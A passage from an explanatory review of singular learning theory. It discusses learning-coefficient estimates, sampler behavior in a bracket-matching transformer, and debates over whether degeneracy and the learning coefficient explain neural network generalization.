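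They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. To measure a component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and computed the same divergence.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace between consecutive checkpoints tended to accompany changes in its causal effect. The Fisher trace is the sum of the Fisher matrix's diagonal entries and measures total curvature. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. This correlation doesn't involve the LLC estimate, and most of it reflects a trend that the components share. The correlation was 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect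 with the median over all components, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component.

At the final checkpoint they also compared causal effects with an LLC estimate from a more carefully controlled sampler. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit. Both figures depend on how the sampler scales its perturbations, although the true λ does not. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the sampler perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical weight in each matrix.

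### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also checked where SGLD goes in a model of this size. They ran it on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, using the reference software's standard settings, including γ = 100 and β = 1/log n. After 160 steps with η = 0.00001, noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001), or 0.04. The median displacement was three times the typical weight size. None of the 48 runs ended with the model's predictions preserved, defined as a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats and small changes in loss and accuracy. Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172, because the gradient steps had in effect trained the model further on the test brackets.

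An earlier survey of all the components used a much weaker data term, and with that term the whole model's loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among all the tokens would give. Increasing γ doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the displacement to 5% of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000, which is so large that the data barely affect the draws and the sampler only reproduces the Gaussian.

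A degenerate minimum has directions in which the weights can move freely, so a large displacement alone doesn't mean the sampler has failed. Here the predictions also changed, so the sampler was no longer sampling the neighborhood of the trained solution. This finding comes from one model and one task, and it doesn't undermine the linear-network test or the stages found in the much smaller transformers. But an LLC estimate for a large model is hard to interpret without checking that the sampled networks still make roughly the same predictions as the trained one.

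### What the estimate adds to the Fisher matrix

To stay within the region where predictions are preserved, Ji and colleagues sampled from a narrow Gaussian, rejected samples outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss. When the Gaussian's width was 2.5% of a typical weight, the mean rise in loss matched the Fisher matrix's quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. Therefore, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, which are the curvatures in its principal directions, almost completely determine the estimate.

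The estimate depends on curvature differently at different temperatures. When nβ is small, it is proportional to the Fisher trace. When nβ is large, it approaches about half the number of directions with noticeable curvature. Changes in this number were more specific to a component than changes in the trace. The changes in the number had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and 0.13 with the median effect over all components.

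But the count was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with the growing importance of the circuit's own components. Ji and colleagues explain this with a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts a normal distribution with mean sθ and variance 1. Its λ is ½ for every nonzero s, yet changing θ from 1 to 0 changes the predictions by s²/2 nats, which can be very small or very large. A circuit component can become more important by having a stronger effect in directions that the data already constrain, which a count of directions does not measure.

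The count also kept growing, by about fifteenfold as nβ increased a hundredfold, because the Fisher eigenvalues decrease gradually with no gap between steep and flat directions. The volume law predicts that the estimate will eventually level off at λ, but it did not do so in the measured range, so these measurements do not determine the learning coefficient.

Slower-than-quadratic growth in the loss, which makes λ differ from half the Fisher rank, had almost no effect on these measurements. At the largest nβ where the correction was sampled, terms beyond the quadratic changed the estimate by a median of 0.03%. These terms became large only when the draws moved farther away, and they followed a trend shared by the components rather than distinguishing them by role.

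In the SGLD runs that strayed from the region, the estimates rose over training along with the model's internal representation of the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46. The local measurements did not show this relationship. However, the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the two may simply have drifted in the same direction.

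Ji and colleagues found a weak local signal beyond the Fisher matrix in pairs of components. They measured how much changing one component alters the network's response to the other, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both. The median partial correlation on new inputs was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for control pairs.

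## Does degeneracy explain generalization?

Large neural networks can fit randomly chosen labels, so they can also represent functions that fit any real training set perfectly but fail on new examples. In practice, training usually finds a function that generalizes, meaning it predicts well on new examples from the same source.

Joar Skalse illustrates the puzzle in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A network with 500,000 parameters generalizes well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, but he would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 to do badly after fitting 50,000 points. A commenter replied that many polynomial fits also improve with extra terms, even after they match the data exactly. Redundant parameters alone can't explain the network's success, because the same network can often fit the correct labels on the training images together with random labels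 on the test images. It could therefore fit the training data and still get the test images wrong.

### What the learning coefficient predicts

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) derives how fast a Bayesian learner's error falls as data accumulate. Error here is the KL divergence from the truth to the prediction, so a perfect prediction has zero error. The expected error is about λ/n if the learner averages its predictions over the posterior, and about (λ + ν)/n if it predicts with a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior.

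The extra term ν is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much predictions vary between posterior draws. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) compares it to specific heat, which in physics reflects how much a system's energy fluctuates. Watanabe showed that ν also determines the gap between training and test error, which is about 2ν/n for both kinds of prediction. Both training errors can be measured up to the same constant, so Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) can estimate the gap without access to the true distribution.

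In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2. With 10,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the expected error is 0.05 nats for the averaged prediction and 0.10 nats for a single draw. For a singular model of the same size with λ = 500, the averaged prediction has an expected error of 0.005 nats. The expected error of a single draw is (500 + ν)/100,000, so it also depends on ν. This matters because a trained network is a single parameter setting.

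The formula can be accurate at moderate n. In a simulation with four models of increasing size, Watanabe predicted errors between 0.027 and 0.034, and the measured averages were within 6% of the predictions.

Because λ depends on the true function, it may be large if that function assigns labels arbitrarily and small if a few hidden units can represent the function. A network that can fit arbitrary labels therefore won't necessarily have a large error on every task.

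### The argument and its premises

Four premises connect Watanabe's results to ordinary training:

1. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favors those with lower λ.
2. Real datasets are large enough for the large-n formulas to hold.
3. SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favors.
4. Solutions with lower λ compute simpler functions, in a sense of "simple" that suits real data.

The first premise follows from the free energy formula under Watanabe's conditions. Skalse objects to a stronger version, in which the posterior concentrates at the points where valleys of minima cross. He argues that this depends on unlimited data and a loss with a convergent power series. Even then, the effect can be weak. For example, when the abx network learns the zero function, the crossing gains only a factor of order log n in posterior weight.

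### Is there enough data?

Classical learning theory guarantees that a wide class of learners will generalize with unlimited data, so Skalse considers results about that limit uninteresting. Watanabe's formula is more informative because it gives the size of the error, but it helps explain why neural networks generalize only if it holds for realistic amounts of data.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who coauthored early measurements of λ in small networks, doubts that degeneracy explains generalization. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he sets SGD aside and argues that the theory fails at realistic n even for a Bayesian learner. First, Watanabe's limit keeps the number of parameters fixed while n grows, so in a network with millions of parameters, the formula's error could be enormous at any achievable n. Second, the theorems need exact singularities, and even a tiny mismatch between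 the data and a simple solution can remove them. In the worst case, the number of examples needed is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob acknowledges that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so he offers two examples.

The first is a network that learns modular addition, addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts this network's free energy, and the prediction matches experiments. To leading order, each hidden unit behaves like an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the free energy comes from many units together rather than from a basin around one singularity. Its leading term is a numerical integral, whereas λ would have to be a rational number.

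The second example approximates a matrix by a product of two others, as in a linear network with one hidden layer. The exact Bayesian prediction is available here and depends only on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Watanabe's formula describes the result well if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. But in trained networks, the i-th singular value of a weight matrix is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but does not publish the derivation.

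Murfet says in the comments on Skalse's post that only experiments can show whether the large-n formulas apply. He points to the toy model of superposition, where the free energy formula worked at fairly small n, and says the question is open for large language models. That toy model has only 18 parameters in the case described above, so it doesn't test Vaintrob's concern about high dimension.

An experiment with polynomials shows how a model can look degenerate without being singular. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 points with inputs between −1 and 1. These models are regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. A likely explanation is that high powers of x are close to zero over most of the interval, so many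 changes to the coefficients barely affect the loss. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients give the same function on a limited range of inputs, which is impossible because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

Near-degeneracy of this kind could also reduce a network's error on finite data, since a direction that barely affects predictions adds little error. On this basis, Vaintrob accepts many of the experimental results and proposes describing them using thermodynamics rather than singularities. The intuition behind the argument would still hold, but Watanabe's theorems would no longer prove it.

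### Does SGD behave like posterior sampling?

Skalse largely accepts the third premise, because he thinks gradient descent and Bayesian sampling behave similarly in experiments. Vaintrob replied that the difference matters more than many people realize. He noted that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize their training examples even though a generalizing solution exists. Skalse answered that memorizing solutions also have some posterior weight, so a sampler would find them occasionally. The question is whether SGD finds them more often than sampling from the posterior would.

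Proponents of the theory don't treat the premise as settled either. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), whose authors include Hoogland and Murfet, acknowledges that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters most probable under the posterior.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain one cause of the mismatch between SGD and the posterior. SGLD adds equal noise in every direction and eventually samples from the posterior. SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions, so its long-run distribution is different. They think it is "likely false" that real training samples from the posterior, and find it more realistic that SGD lands in each basin with probability proportional to its volume but doesn't follow the posterior within the basin.

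They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had trained to do badly on a held-out set. The badly generalizing network had a smaller volume, meaning that a random draw of parameters was less likely to land near it and give almost the same predictions. This links volume to generalization, but it doesn't show that λ is responsible. As the tolerance decreased, the volumes shrank at about the rate expected of a regular model. This isn't evidence against degeneracy, because the method measures distances along random directions, and nearly all of these have some curvature even at a degenerate minimum.

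*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. Assuming large batches, it derives a long-run distribution over the weights proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the training loss and D depends on λ and on how freely SGD moves. This is a posterior with an altered temperature, and the paper's experiments support the correspondence. However, the derivation treats λ as constant within a region, while the argument about generalization depends on SGD favoring some regions over others with different λ.

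*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that a Bayesian theory agrees with networks trained by Adam, a common variant of SGD, but only when runs that got stuck at poor minima are excluded. A Bayesian sampler would eventually escape such minima, while training without noise may never escape them.

Some researchers now make weaker assumptions. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes an approach that treats the neighborhood of whatever parameters SGD has reached as a Bayesian model. This gives a reason to measure λ there, but not to expect SGD to tend toward low values.

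### Steering training by changing λ

If SGD does favor low λ, then raising the λ of one solution should make SGD less likely to find it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this with small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts properly nested strings, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree on strings such as "))((", so these appear only in the test. A network scores near 1 on the test if it has learned the nesting rule and near 0 if it has learned the counting rule.

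Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change λ for each rule. They then generated more examples of the types with the largest differences and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

| Training data | Estimated LLC compared with the original data | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting, nearly unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
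| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also shifted training in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had expected them to do this by raising the LLC for counting, but the strings lowered the LLC for nesting instead.

The experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers used the estimates to choose the intervention, then observed the result. But it doesn't isolate the posterior as the cause, because the added examples may just make one rule slower to learn, which would favor the other rule under many theories of training. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

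The result also shows a limit to how well λ/n explains generalization. Both rules are perfect on new strings from the training distribution and differ only on strings that the training data exclude, so the formula gives no reason to call either one a failure.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse mainly objects to the fourth premise. How a model behaves on limited data depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and he argues that singular learning theory gives too little information about either. A model could satisfy all of Watanabe's assumptions and still have its lowest λ at a complicated function.

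Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters and one training point, (1, 1). Its five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters. He claims that λ is lower for a more complicated solution because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged, but this is wrong for his model. With enough different inputs to identify the polynomial, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial because each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favors the simpler function.

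Murfet was unsure about the calculation but agreed that some model must have the property Skalse wanted. One with two parameters is

f(x) = x⁴ + a²b(1 − x⁴).

Every function in this model passes through the training point (1, 1), so the posterior equals the prior. The function is x⁴ when a²b = 0 and the constant 1 when a²b = 1. If the true function is x⁴, the excess loss is proportional to a⁴b², so λ = 1/4, compared with 1/2 if the true function is the constant. If the prior is uniform from −2 to 2 for both parameters, a²b has about a 7% probability of being within 0.01 of 0 and about a 0.2% probability of being within 0.01 of 1. The posterior therefore favors x⁴, the more complicated function, as Skalse argued could happen.

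Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a particular model, and that it was never meant to measure simplicity independently of a model. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all. The remaining gaps are the ones in premises 2 and 3, together with the relatively finite variance condition. But he said the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Skalse responded that this was "basically exactly" his criticism.

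Murfet and Skalse still disagree about the best way forward. Murfet considers it progress to reduce the second question to why networks have low loss, low λ and low ν on natural data. Skalse agrees that this reduction is nontrivial but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly. Exact values of λ and ν would help with Murfet's approach, but Kurumadani notes that general formulas are largely unknown even for networks with one hidden layer.

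In his account, randomly drawn weights produce a function of complexity K with probability roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If SGD resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function. Scherlis and Belrose cite experiments on very simple tasks in which networks found by guessing weights at random until they fit the data generalize similarly to networks trained by gradient descent. Nobody could repeat this with a language model, since Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of randomly drawing a close match to a trained Pythia model with 31 million parameters at one in 10^360,000,000.

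A commenter on Skalse's post showed that his account also leaves part of the second question open. Specifying a region that fills a fraction 2^(−k) of parameter space takes about k bits, so a function that occupies a large fraction has a short description, provided that the parameter-function map is itself simple. Complicated functions therefore have low probability in any simple model, even polynomial fits that generalize badly. This argument does not explain why networks give high probability to so many of the simple functions that are useful.

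Hoogland gave a reason to expect low λ and simplicity to be correlated in networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function. When two neighboring pieces have the same slope, the boundary between them can move without changing the function, so a simpler function has an extra flat direction. Skalse agreed that the two are almost certainly correlated in neural networks, but argued that this is a fact about networks that doesn't follow from Watanabe's general theorems.

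### Evidence from image classifiers and grokking

Lau and colleagues looked for this correlation in ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR10. They raised the learning rate, reduced the batch size or increased the momentum, changing one setting at a time. Each change strengthens implicit regularization, the training method's tendency to favor some solutions over others. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, but those with stronger implicit regularization had lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy.

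The pattern fits the argument, but changing the learning rate affects many properties of a network at once. The estimated LLC also depends on ordinary curvature at the sampler's scale, so the experiment can't distinguish an explanation based on low λ from the older idea that flat minima generalize better.

Grokking allows a closer comparison, because the same network first memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 squaring units to add numbers modulo 53. They estimated the LLC from training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, it rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples increased. The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same path until the networks had generalized, then rose while the LLC continued to fall.

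Their exact formulas do not establish that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. For this network, the formulas give 80,896 for a generalizing solution, only 512 below half the parameter count, and at most 27,136 for a memorizing solution. This order is the opposite of the one they infer from the experiment, but the two values aren't comparable because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed. The generalizing value would be lower if many hidden units were redundant, but the final estimated LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, which suggests that they were not.

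Lakkapragada tested whether free energy also predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same kind of task, 168 grokked. The time between memorizing and generalizing was related to the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. A second test, on the toy model of superposition, was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions. His hypothesis came from chemistry, where reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, but he had no way to measure such barriers in a network.

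He also mentions a regression task with sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower estimated LLC than a small model that generalized. The wide network's solution looked simpler because the network had so many redundant parameters. A lower estimate in one architecture than in another is therefore not a sign of better generalization.
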